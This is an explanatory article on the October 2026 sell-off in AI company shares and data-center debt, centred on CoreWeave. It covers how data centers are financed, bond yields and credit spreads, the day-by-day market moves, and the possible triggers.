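# The October 2026 sell-off in AI stocks and data-center debt

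## How did AI data centers come to be built with borrowed money?

In mid-October 2026 investors sold the shares of AI companies and the bonds of firms that run AI data centers, and prices fell sharply. The selling centered on CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, and spread to chip makers and large borrowers such as Oracle, the database and cloud company. South Korea fared worst, with its main share index, the KOSPI, having its worst week since October 2008. Sellers doubted that AI would bring in enough revenue to repay what companies had borrowed to build data centers. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), put CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion and called the episode one of the deepest crises of confidence since the build-out began.

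Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, do most of the building. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, on many lists, Oracle, and all of them had large, profitable businesses before AI. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that mainly buy AI chips, often on credit, and rent them out. Both groups report their spending on chips, buildings and power equipment as capital spending, meaning money spent on lasting assets. Hyperscalers covered nearly all of their capital spending from profits for the first two or three years of the boom, but by the autumn of 2026 they could not, or at least chose not to.

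### One data center, from order to income

Suppose a developer builds a data center for a neocloud, which rents the computing power to an AI lab. The developer first finds a site with enough electricity and looks for a tenant before building much, because lenders will advance construction money against a signed lease. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes developers borrowing against leases from the big technology companies, whose credit lenders trust more than the developer's own.

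The neocloud then orders chips, mostly from Nvidia, and has to pay for them at about the time they arrive. The equipment tends to cost more than the building around it. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the hyperscalers' accounts, Alphabet put roughly 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking gear and 35% into data centers. The last party is the AI lab, which signs up for several years of computing power. Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the machines.

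Data centers cost money long before they bring any in. Meta has agreed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects, in Louisiana and Texas, and then to rent the finished sites. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will start paying rent in 2028 for Texas and 2029 for Louisiana. Other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $33 billion or so and wait years for the first payment. Delays lengthen the wait. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

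In a hypothetical example, a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan secured by the chips. The loan charges 10% interest and is repaid in five equal yearly installments of $211 million. The neocloud's customer pays $350 million a year, of which $90 million goes to power, rent and staff. The remaining $260 million covers the installment with $49 million to spare. If the customer stops paying after two years, the neocloud still owes $525 million. If the lender then seizes the chips and sells them for $400 million, the lender is $125 million short, and the neocloud has lost the chips and about half of the money it put in. If the neocloud quickly finds a new customer at the same price, nobody loses much. The size of the losses therefore depends mostly on the resale price of used chips and how quickly someone else wants them.

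### Ways of paying, and who loses

A company that pays for data centers out of its own cash flow takes on no debt to build them. If it loses a customer, its shareholders take the loss, and no lender can force a sale.

Corporate bonds are backed by the whole company. A buyer of Amazon's bonds has a claim on all of Amazon, including its warehouses and advertising business, but no special claim on any one data center. If a tenant in one building stops paying, Amazon still pays interest on its bonds and its shareholders earn a little less. Bondholders lose only if Amazon itself cannot pay. A corporate bond offers much less protection when the issuer is a neocloud with one line of business and a handful of customers, because if its data centers lose their tenants, it has no other business to cover the payments.

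A convertible note is a bond that the investor can swap for shares at a fixed price, usually well above the share price when the note is issued. In return for that right, the investor accepts a low interest rate. If the shares rise past the fixed price, the investor swaps and the company doesn't have to repay the cash. If the shares fall, the investor wants the money back, quite possibly when the company has trouble borrowing. The notes normally have no collateral, so in a default their holders are repaid after the lenders who have a claim on the chips.

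Project-level debt works as in the worked example, except that a separate company usually owns the chips or the building and is the only borrower. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describe the common version in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. Several sponsors put equity into the separate company, which sells its debt privately. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or agrees to buy the capacity, and may add guarantees. If the tenant stops paying, the sponsors lose their equity first and the lenders lose next. The lenders can seize the project's assets but generally have no claim on the sponsors' other property.

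Guarantees change that order. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, makers of AI chips often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that serve as collateral. In the example above, a guarantee of $525 million would have repaid the lender in full and moved the $125 million loss to the chip maker. The lender then has less reason to worry about the neocloud, and the chip maker has a liability not included in its reported debt.

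Leases raise a similar difficulty. The BIS economists point out that a hyperscaler that rents replaces a large upfront payment with operating costs spread over many years. If it stops paying, the landlord loses the rent and the landlord's lenders may then lose money too, though both can pursue the tenant for what it agreed to pay. Such a claim is worth a great deal against Microsoft but perhaps very little against a struggling neocloud. A lease on a building that has not opened yet does not count as debt in the tenant's accounts. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of these leases at seven large technology companies, along with more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and resale guarantees. Lichtenberg notes that it also cautioned that these sums are "not directly comparable" with debt. They include payments due over many years, without discounting the distant ones,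 and a company would owe some of the guarantees only if things went wrong.

In private credit, investment funds and insurers lend directly, without a bank or a public bond sale, and they have bought much of the project-level debt. Life insurers, business development companies, and funds that buy low-rated bonds hold the riskier slices of data-center debt. Business development companies are investment funds that lend to firms and often sell their own shares to the public. When a data-center loan fails, the loss falls on the fund's investors or, if an insurer's own capital runs out, on its policyholders. Outsiders get little warning, because private lenders do not have to publish their terms and their loans rarely trade.

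### Prices, yields and the cost of insurance

Much of the news in October 2026 was about bond yields. Suppose a company sells a five-year bond for $1,000. The bond pays $60 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end, so a buyer at that price earns 6% a year, which is the bond's yield. Then investors start to worry, and the bond sells for $800. The new buyer still collects $60 a year and also gains $200 when the bond matures, for a yield of about 11.5% a year. The yield has risen because the price fell while the payments stayed the same.

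This doesn't cost the company anything at first, because it still pays $60. But when it needs to borrow again, nobody will lend to it at 6% while its existing bonds offer 11.5%. New borrowing therefore costs nearly twice as much, even if it only replaces debt that falls due. This soon affects a builder that must keep borrowing to finish its data centers, but may hardly affect one that has finished building and has ten-year debt.

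Part of any yield is the going rate for lending to the government. If a five-year US Treasury bond yields 5%, the example company's bond yielded 1 percentage point more than the Treasury at the start and 6.5 points more after the fall. This gap is called the credit spread. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so it rose from 100 to 650. Treasury yields were also rising in October, so a company's yield could go up while its spread stayed the same, even though lenders' view of the company had not changed.

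Ratings agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. On S&P's scale, grades from AAA down to BBB− are investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called junk bonds and carry a substantial risk of default. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold few or no junk bonds, so a company that drops below investment grade loses a large group of lenders at once. The big hyperscalers are rated well within investment grade, while neoclouds mostly borrow at junk ratings.

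Investors can also insure against a default with a credit default swap (CDS), in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. In mid-October the price for CoreWeave reached about 1,000 basis points, or $1 million a year for the same coverage, which Reuters said implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years.

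Converting a CDS fee into a chance of default requires an assumption about how much lenders would lose. A seller breaks even when the yearly fee equals the yearly risk of default times the share of the money lenders would lose. If they would lose half, a 10% fee corresponds to a default risk of 20% a year, and the chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63%. If they would lose 60%, a more common assumption, the same fee gives 57%. Both numbers probably overstate the risk sellers expect, because sellers also want to be paid for taking it on. Changes in a CDS price are more informative than its level.

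### From cash to debt

Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, wrote in February 2026 that hyperscalers appeared to have paid for much of the spending on AI data centers since 2023 from retained earnings, the profits they had kept. Analysts put that spending at $500–600 billion. The Edge Singapore had reported in December 2025 that the Bank of England still saw the hyperscalers' cash as the main source of money, but expected outsiders to finance about half of the next $5 trillion, largely through debt.

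The scale of spending changed in 2026. The table gives Fitzgerald's record of what the four largest spenders forecast for their own 2026 capital spending at three points in the year.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
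| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, which was 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. All the early hints about 2027 suggested they would spend more, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

Profits also grew, but more slowly than capital spending. As early as June, Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capital spending for the year would be $770 billion, equal to all the cash from their operations. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined. In the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft.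 Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the three months to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, as Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, calculates from the company's filings. Amazon had to cover the $35 billion difference from savings or from investors.

A company in that position can slow down, but none of the four wanted to. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded that it "might be more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon could fund its plan. A company can also sell new shares, and Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) covered in June. But the companies mostly borrowed. Chip makers had less need to borrow. *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (EconoTimes, 2026)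 reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed found semiconductor producers were financing their growth internally while data-center builders relied increasingly on debt. Even so, Nvidia set out in June to sell $20 billion of bonds, its first such sale since 2021.

Estimates of this borrowing vary. The Federal Reserve put debt issued for advanced computing at $130 billion in all of 2023 and more than $680 billion in 2026 by October. Over the same period, its share of investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies rose from under 6% to about 31%. *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives a lower total for 2026 despite covering a longer period, with $599 billion by late November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion by July 2026 and, according to Pound Sterling Live (2026), $322 billion in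 2025.

These totals differ because each uses its own definition of AI debt, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed includes bonds that companies sell only to large institutions but leaves out loans placed directly with a few private lenders. Even the highest figure therefore misses part of the private credit. All of the totals are far higher for 2026 than for the year before.

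Hyperscalers issued only about 40% of the debt in Goldman's July count, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The rest came from other companies involved in the build-out. The same report put private data-center deals at nearly $200 billion since the start of 2025. The headline number combines loans with different risks, because repayment depends on Google's search profits in Alphabet's case and on a few contracts and some chips in a neocloud's.

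By late October, hyperscalers and data-center developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for about a third of the growth in global bond sales. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) reports that Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, governments included. Fortune (2026) noted at the end of August that the ratings agency S&P Global already saw some fatigue among bond buyers.

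Not all officials were alarmed. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in an August interview in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing and that he was "not as worried" about it for the time being. That was a fair description of hyperscalers, but it fits loss-making neoclouds badly. An opinion piece at interest.co.nz pointed out that repayment dates are fixed while revenue is a guess, so any data center can be busy and still not earn enough to service its debt.

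At the start of October 2026 most markets showed little sign of strain. Shares were expensive by historical standards, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. Credit spreads were narrow. They were still below their long-run median in the Fed's November report, which used data up to October 28, and only junk-bond spreads had widened, slightly, since the previous report. Treasury yields had risen a good deal, which made all new borrowing more expensive. A few AI companies had trouble going public, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia, which delayed its listing. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, took the delay as a sign of discomfort with prices. When the Fed asked 23 market professionals in September and October what could threaten the financial system, 87% named AI, up from 50% in May.

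## What fell, what rose and in what order between 5 and 16 October 2026?

US share prices were at record highs when the selling began. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, reached its record on Tuesday, October 6. So did the Nasdaq Composite, which covers every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange and is weighted heavily toward technology. By the close on Friday, October 16, the S&P 500 was about 2% below its record and the Nasdaq Composite about 5.3% below, according to *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied* (Sterling, 2026). Those falls were modest for a sell-off that gave South Korea's stock market its worst week since 2008. AI shares fell much further than the indexes, but many other shares rose.

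### October 5–9: chip stocks turn first

The S&P 500 slipped in the two sessions after its record. During one of them, yields on long-dated Treasury bonds again reached their highest levels in decades, then eased when an auction of ten-year Treasuries drew unusually strong demand. TheStreet Pro's *Stocks Slip From Records But Pare Losses After Strong 10-Year Auction* credits the auction with helping large companies' shares recover part of that day's losses. On Friday, October 9, the S&P 500 rose 0.6%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, gained 423 points, or 0.8%, according to Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026).

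Chip makers were one of two groups of shares that missed the rally. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.48% as Dow Rises 0.68%* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), the usual measure of US-listed chip stocks, fell for eight sessions in a row through October 16, its longest such run since 2008. That puts the first fall on October 7, the day after the S&P 500's record. Chip stocks had fallen for four sessions before the two-day slide in CoreWeave's bonds began on October 13.

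The other group was small companies. The Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 of them, fell for a fifth week in a row, its longest losing streak since 2022. TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs* quotes Tatiana Darie, a Bloomberg strategist, who blamed high interest rates and thought the strain was most visible in small companies. It also quotes Adam Crisafulli of Vital Knowledge, a market research firm, who was already writing of a sell-off in AI-linked technology shares. He blamed "extreme positioning imbalances", meaning that too many investors had made the same bet, and expected more selling before any lasting recovery.

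The ten-year Treasury yield ended that week at 5.24%, down 4 basis points. Yields fell on Treasuries of every maturity for the first time in six weeks.

### October 12–16: the order of events

Seoul is 13 hours ahead of New York in October, so it is easy to put the second week's events in the wrong order. Regular share trading in New York ends at 4 p.m., which is 5 a.m. the next day in Seoul. The Korean market opens at 9 a.m. and closes at 3:30 p.m., or 2:30 a.m. in New York. A fall in Seoul on a Thursday therefore comes after Wednesday's trading in New York and before Thursday's.

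On Monday, October 12, US shares traded as usual, but the Treasury market was closed for a holiday. That day, Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, said capital was now the biggest constraint on AI's growth. Investors started selling CoreWeave's bonds on Tuesday.

On Wednesday, October 14, a higher-than-expected inflation figure briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30% early in the day. CoreWeave's shares then lost about 15.5%, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. Barclays analyst Tim Long also downgraded the server makers Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, writing that valuations of such companies "have run too far". By evening the jump in Treasury yields had reversed. Phillips and Peck interpreted the reversal as a flight to safety caused by nerves about AI, though they found the immediate cause of the day's selling hard to identify.

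Seoul was the next big market to trade. On Thursday, October 15, the KOSPI fell 7.5% to 5,554, its lowest close since April 8, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI's Week-to-Date Loss Reaches 15.5% as Bitcoin (BTC) Falls to $80,154* (2026). New York opened several hours later, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped at first, as CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) describes. Stocks then recovered to end the day mostly higher, according to dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Plunges To One-Month Low Amid Renewed Tech Sell-Off* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly backed CoreWeave, according to 杨's *信贷恐慌击穿AI交易* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The same site reports that the Dow closed more than 1% up and the Nasdaq Composite just above its starting point, while the SOX fell for a seventh day.

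The KOSPI regained 2.05% on Friday, October 16, after New York stocks recovered, and other Asian and European markets also closed higher. New York stocks then fell again. CoreWeave lost another 12%, a jump in oil prices added to investors' worries, and the Nasdaq Composite did worse than the S&P 500 or the Dow.

The table gives index levels at Friday's close and changes from the previous Friday's close. The figures for October 12–16 and for the year come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), and those for October 5–9 come from TheStreet Pro.

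| Index | Close, October 16 | October 5–9 | October 12–16 | 2026 to October 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,659.44 | +1.2% | −1.9% | +11.9% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 52,002.41 | +0.9% | +0.7% | +8.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 26,140.03 | +0.6% | −4.5% | +12.5% |
| Russell 2000 | 2,721.37 | −0.9% | −3.0% | +9.6% |

Over the two weeks, the S&P 500 lost about 0.8% and the Nasdaq Composite about 3.9%, while the Dow gained about 1.6%. The S&P 500 lost 152 points in the second week, 85 of them on Friday. The Dow was flat or down for that week at Wednesday's close, so its weekly gain came entirely from Thursday's rebound. EconoTimes calculates that the gap between the Dow's and the Nasdaq Composite's performance that week was the widest since July 2002.

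Some reports give a larger fall for "the Nasdaq", of about 5.5%. That figure is for the Nasdaq 100, which contains only the 100 largest non-financial companies on the exchange. It comes from another Wallstreetcn article, *华尔街腹背受敌* (张, 2026), which covers the same five sessions, October 12–16, and calls the fall the index's largest weekly loss since the turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025. The article's summary shortens the index's name to the Chinese equivalent of "Nasdaq", which would explain why readers confused the two indexes. *The Weekly Close* (Holloway, 2026) puts the Nasdaq 100's loss slightly higher, at 5.64%. The broader Nasdaq Composite had fallen further as recently as June.

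Reports written before Friday's close cause similar confusion. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026), had the S&P 500 heading for its steepest weekly loss since January and the SOX down 2.5% on the day. The Associated Press, using final figures, called the S&P 500's week its worst since June. The difference may come from a small recovery in the last minutes of trading, since the index was down 2.07% for the week when Reuters wrote and 1.95% at the close. The SOX fell further and ended Friday down 3.83%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

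### Government bonds, credit, volatility and bitcoin

Treasury bonds gained while AI shares fell. The ten-year yield rose from 5.24% on October 9 to above 5.30% during trading on October 14, then ended the week near 5.09%. The drop of about 15 basis points over the week adds a little over 1% to the price of a ten-year bond. Longer bonds gained more. The 30-year yield had its largest weekly fall in more than a year, 杨 reports, and finished at about 5.44%.

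Treasuries gave investors no such protection on Friday. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Buckles on Fear This Boom Is an AI Bubble* reports that the ten-year yield rose 0.2 basis points, practically no change, even though the S&P 500 lost 1.1%. 张 attributes this to oil. Brent crude, the international benchmark, had reached about $110 a barrel, and buyers of long-term bonds worry about inflation because it erodes fixed payments. Investors moved money into Treasuries on Wednesday and Thursday, but by Friday their fear of inflation roughly matched their demand for safety.

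The damage to corporate debt was narrow. Credit spreads on investment-grade bonds stayed near the low end of their five-year range, according to 张. Lenders were demanding more than 15% a year from CoreWeave but hardly any extra from well-rated companies. Spreads could still have widened later, because corporate bonds often react more slowly than shares, but a general loss of trust in borrowers would probably have widened them within the week.

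The VIX, an index calculated from option prices, measures how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. Wallstreetcn reported that the VIX briefly passed 22 on October 16. That level implies that the S&P 500 will move by less than about 1.4% on roughly two days in three. The VIX's long-run average is about 20, and it closed above 80 in the autumn of 2008 and in March 2020.

Bitcoin fell as low as $80,154 on October 15, its lowest price since September 20, then traded around $81,500 later that day. Investors often sell bitcoin early when they want to reduce risk, so the drop fits a nervous market, though it was far from a collapse.

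### A panic or a move out of one sector?

In a general panic, shares fall in nearly every industry, including food and medicine, where sales depend little on the economy. Bank shares tend to do badly because investors expect more borrowers to default. Credit spreads widen for both strong and weak borrowers, and the VIX rises sharply. Treasuries usually gain, but for some days in March 2020 investors were so short of cash that they sold Treasuries too.

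When investors want to get out of only one sector, they move their money into others, which traders call a rotation. Shares in that sector fall and others rise, so the overall index moves much less than its worst-performing shares. Credit spreads widen for companies in that sector and stay about the same elsewhere.

The week of October 12–16 looked much more like a rotation. Sterling compared 11 exchange-traded funds, each holding the S&P 500 companies in one sector, and seven of them rose. Consumer staples (food, drink and household goods) gained 5.0%, energy 4.9%, health care 3.5% and materials 3.0%. Utilities, financial companies and real estate rose by between 1% and 2%. Communication services, consumer discretionary and industrial companies each lost less than 1%. Technology lost 7.7%, and a separate fund of chip stocks lost 10.5%.

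Those figures imply that the rest of the S&P 500 rose on average. If technology makes up a third of the index by value, a 7.7% fall in that third takes about 2.6% off the whole index. The index lost only 1.9%, so the other two-thirds must have gained about 1%. This is a rough estimate because the technology fund doesn't weight companies exactly as the S&P 500 does.

Selling was broader on Friday but still concentrated in technology. Veiga (2026) reports in *Wall Street stocks sink as tech sell-off rattles markets* that all but seven of the 75 technology companies in the S&P 500 fell, compared with only slightly more than half of the companies in the whole index. This means that about as many shares outside technology rose as fell.

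Losses were also uneven within technology, and the worst were at companies that build or equip data centers. Over the week CoreWeave lost 25.2%, Hewlett Packard Enterprise 25.0% and Dell 22.9%. Arista Networks, which makes networking gear for data centers, lost 18.3%. Nvidia lost only 6.6%. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, gained 7.4%, about as much as Walmart or Coca-Cola. Apple, which has spent more cautiously on AI than its rivals, edged up on Friday while most of the sector fell.

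The gain in bank shares may be the strongest evidence against a panic. Investors who expected AI loans to bring down lenders would have sold banks that week, but the fund of financial companies rose 1.4%. It helped that regional banks such as M&T and Citizens had just reported good quarterly results. But private funds and insurers hold much of the riskiest data-center debt, and the gain in bank shares is weaker evidence about them.

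Some of the evidence doesn't fit a simple rotation, because weak and small companies well beyond data centers also fell. The Russell 2000 lost 3.0%, its sixth weekly fall in a row, although most of the AI boom took place outside small companies. They had been falling since early September, probably because of interest rates, so the AI scare may have had little to do with it. On Friday, 263 shares on the Nasdaq exchange hit their lowest price in a year and only 49 hit their highest. In the S&P 500, whose members are larger, there were 19 new highs and one new low.

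The sectors that gained also show that investors had become more cautious. They preferred companies that make soap and medicine to car makers, hotels and machinery companies. If they had given up on AI but stayed confident about the economy, they would probably have been just as willing to buy the second group. Energy shares had a separate reason to rise, because oil was getting more expensive. Rob Haworth, an investment strategist at US Bank Wealth Management, saw "some fear in the market" on Friday and thought investors were avoiding risk ahead of the weekend.

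Analysts disagreed about what the week meant. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, thought AI companies' share prices had included a bubble premium that was starting to shrink. Lorenzo Di Mattia, who runs the hedge fund Sibilla Capital, expected companies to cut their spending plans eventually as borrowing became too expensive. He held a small bet against US shares at the time, so he stood to gain if others agreed with him.

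Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, still recommended holding more technology shares than usual because he believed their prices already reflected most of the bad news. Cathie Wood's firm, ARK Investment Management, bought more shares in CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. She compared the worry about CoreWeave's borrowing costs to an earlier scare over the bonds of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that later benefited as its industry grew. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said the shortage of financing was uncomfortable for the whole supply chain, but called it a stage every industry goes through as it matures.

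O'Rourke and Lerner disagreed about whether AI shares were worth their price. Evidence of rotation can't settle that, because it shows only where money went in one week. Overpriced shares can fall for months while the rest of the market does well.

Investors had also been moving out of chip stocks for some time. In July, 82% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America called owning chip shares the most crowded trade, meaning the bet that too many investors had made at once. By October the figure was 45%, still the highest for any trade. JPMorgan strategists thought a recovery in AI shares would be harder than after a sell-off in July, because small investors were buying less and companies' purchases of their own shares offered limited support. Fewer traders had also bet on a fall, and such traders speed up a recovery when they have to buy shares back to close their bets.

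## What set off the selling?

No single piece of news explains why investors sold AI shares and bonds in the second week of October. Phillips and Peck suspected that rising interest rates contributed to Wednesday's selling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Leads a Broad Sell-Off in Compute and Data-Center Stocks* (2026) found no single catalyst for Friday morning's losses. The five biggest losers it listed were all computing or data-center companies.

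CoreWeave's bonds began to fall on Tuesday, October 13, so the proposed triggers that came later may have prolonged the selling but can't have started it.

| Date in New York | News |
|---|---|
| September 16 | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates |
| October 8 (evening) | Firmus drops its share listing |
| October 12 | Broadcom's chief executive calls capital the biggest constraint on AI |
| October 13 | CoreWeave's bonds begin to fall |
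| October 14 | Consumer price report; Barclays downgrades two server makers |
| October 16 | Oil rises more than 3% |

### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CONSUMER PRICE INDEX* (2026) came out on Wednesday, an hour before the stock market opened. Consumer prices rose 0.6% in September, as economists had forecast, and 3.7% over 12 months, up from 3.4% in August. Gasoline rose 9.1% in the month and accounted for more than half of the increase. Core prices, which leave out food and energy, rose 0.3%, more than the 0.2% economists had expected.

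That tenth of a percentage point suggested that inflation was spreading beyond fuel. A central bank can do little about the price of oil, so it pays more attention to the core figure. According to KSL's *Inflation heats up in September*, traders raised the chance of a rate rise at the Fed's October 27–28 meeting from about 22% before the inflation report to about 52% afterward. The Straits Times reports that producer prices, which businesses receive for their goods and services, also rose faster than expected that week.

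The consumer price report could explain why Treasury yields jumped and US shares opened lower on Wednesday morning, but not why the selling began, since chip stocks had already been falling for a week and CoreWeave's bonds for a day. The odds of an October rate rise had also been shrinking before the report, because job growth was weak in September and an inflation measure that the Fed watches closely had come in low for July and August. A rise that month looked unlikely when investors sold CoreWeave's bonds on Tuesday.

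The Fed had already raised interest rates once that autumn. On September 16, its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced an increase of a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75–4% (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates in search of ‘timelier’ drop in inflation* (2026) confirms that the vote was unanimous. Warsh said "we removed a dose of accommodation". Accommodation is central bankers' term for interest rates low enough to encourage borrowing, so removing some of it means raising rates. When Warsh used the phrase again in Bangkok on October 16, Kiplinger mistakenly explained it as a reference to a cut.

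That rate rise can't have been the trigger, since the S&P 500 set its record almost three weeks later. But it did show that rates were heading up. The median Fed official expected a rate of 4.1% at the end of 2026, which meant one more quarter-point rise.

Fear of a rate rise explains the selling after Wednesday less well. Traders put the chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged in October at 72.3% on Thursday and 85.1% on Friday. Almost nobody expected a cut, so the implied chance of a rise had dropped from about 52% to 15% in two days. Most US shares recovered on Thursday as the fear faded, but chip stocks fell for a seventh session in a row. CoreWeave lost another 12% on Friday, even though the fear faded further and the two-year Treasury yield fell.

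This evidence has two weaknesses. First, central banks are less inclined to raise rates when share prices slump, so the selling of AI shares may itself have made a rise less likely. Second, traders mostly still expected a rise, but later. Barclays expected quarter-point increases in both December and January, and the two-year Treasury yield, at 4.72%, was still about 0.7 percentage points above the top of the Fed's range. Companies that needed to borrow in 2027 therefore still had reason to worry about higher rates.

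### Oil

Oil rose more than 3% on Friday as traders worried about supplies from the Middle East, where the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. CoreWeave had already been falling for days, so Friday's rise in oil came too late to have set off the selling.

Oil did have a slower effect. Energy prices had risen 20.4% in 12 months and accounted for much of the inflation the Fed was trying to bring down. Rob Haworth of US Bank Wealth Management pointed out that high oil prices also tend to reduce how much investors will pay for each dollar of a company's profit. But that would hurt expensive shares of every kind, and it doesn't explain why a firm that rents out chips lost a quarter of its value in a week when health care companies gained 3.5%. Oil probably added to the caution before the weekend and did little else.

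### How much damage can a higher rate do?

Higher interest rates hurt an indebted company when it has to replace old loans. Suppose a company owes $10 billion at 9% and earns $1.2 billion a year before interest. It pays its lenders $900 million and keeps $300 million. If it had to replace all the debt at 10%, it would keep $200 million. At 15%, about what investors were demanding on CoreWeave's bonds, it would owe $1.5 billion in interest and lose $300 million. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that people took "a dim view of speculative borrowing" that companies would have to refinance at such rates.

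Very little of that 15% came from the Fed. Treasuries of similar length yielded about 5%, so the other 10 percentage points were credit spread. A quarter-point rise by the Fed would cost the company in the example $25 million a year, compared with $600 million a year for the move from 9% to 15%.

Interest rates also affect companies with no debt, because investors pay less for distant profits when rates rise. An investor who wants to earn 8% a year will pay 100 / 1.08^10, or $46.32, for $100 of profit ten years from now. If the investor wants 9%, the price drops to $42.24, which is 8.8% less. The same change takes only 0.9% off the price of $100 due next year, from $92.59 to $91.74. Shares in AI companies that expect to make most of their money in the 2030s are therefore far more sensitive to interest rates than shares in a supermarket chain.

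Wednesday's change in rates was tiny by comparison. The ten-year Treasury yield peaked perhaps 0.07 percentage points above where it ended the previous week. Raising the investor's 8% to 8.07% lowers the value of the distant $100 by about 0.6%. Debt magnifies the effect on shares because lenders are still owed the same amount when the business loses value. If lenders had financed two-thirds of the company, its shares would lose nearly 2%. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day, and Treasury yields had come back down by the evening.

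### Bad news from inside the AI industry

The clearest bad news before CoreWeave's bonds fell came from Firmus, an Australian data-center operator that abandoned its initial public offering. Some reports, including Phillips and Peck's, wrongly described the listing as delayed. *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reports that demand was lukewarm for what would have been the second-largest new share sale in Australia's history. Firmus blamed market conditions and said it would raise money privately.

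Firmus withdrew its IPO on the morning of October 9 in Sydney, still the evening of October 8 in New York. Because the Treasury market closed for a holiday on Monday, Tuesday was only the second normal day of bond trading after the news. Like CoreWeave, Firmus rents out computing power, has Nvidia as a backer, and needed outsiders' money to build. *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026) links the withdrawal to doubts about that whole line of business.

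Firmus gave bond investors a reason to ask who would supply the next round of money, but there is no direct evidence that they sold CoreWeave because of it. AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026) reports that investors objected to Firmus's valuation, and an investor who believed in AI could easily have done the same. The planned share price valued the company at $30.6 billion, nearly three times the $10.5 billion at which it had raised money at the start of August. It had two sites in operation and five more at an early stage. The S&P 500 rose 0.6% on the first day of US trading after the news.

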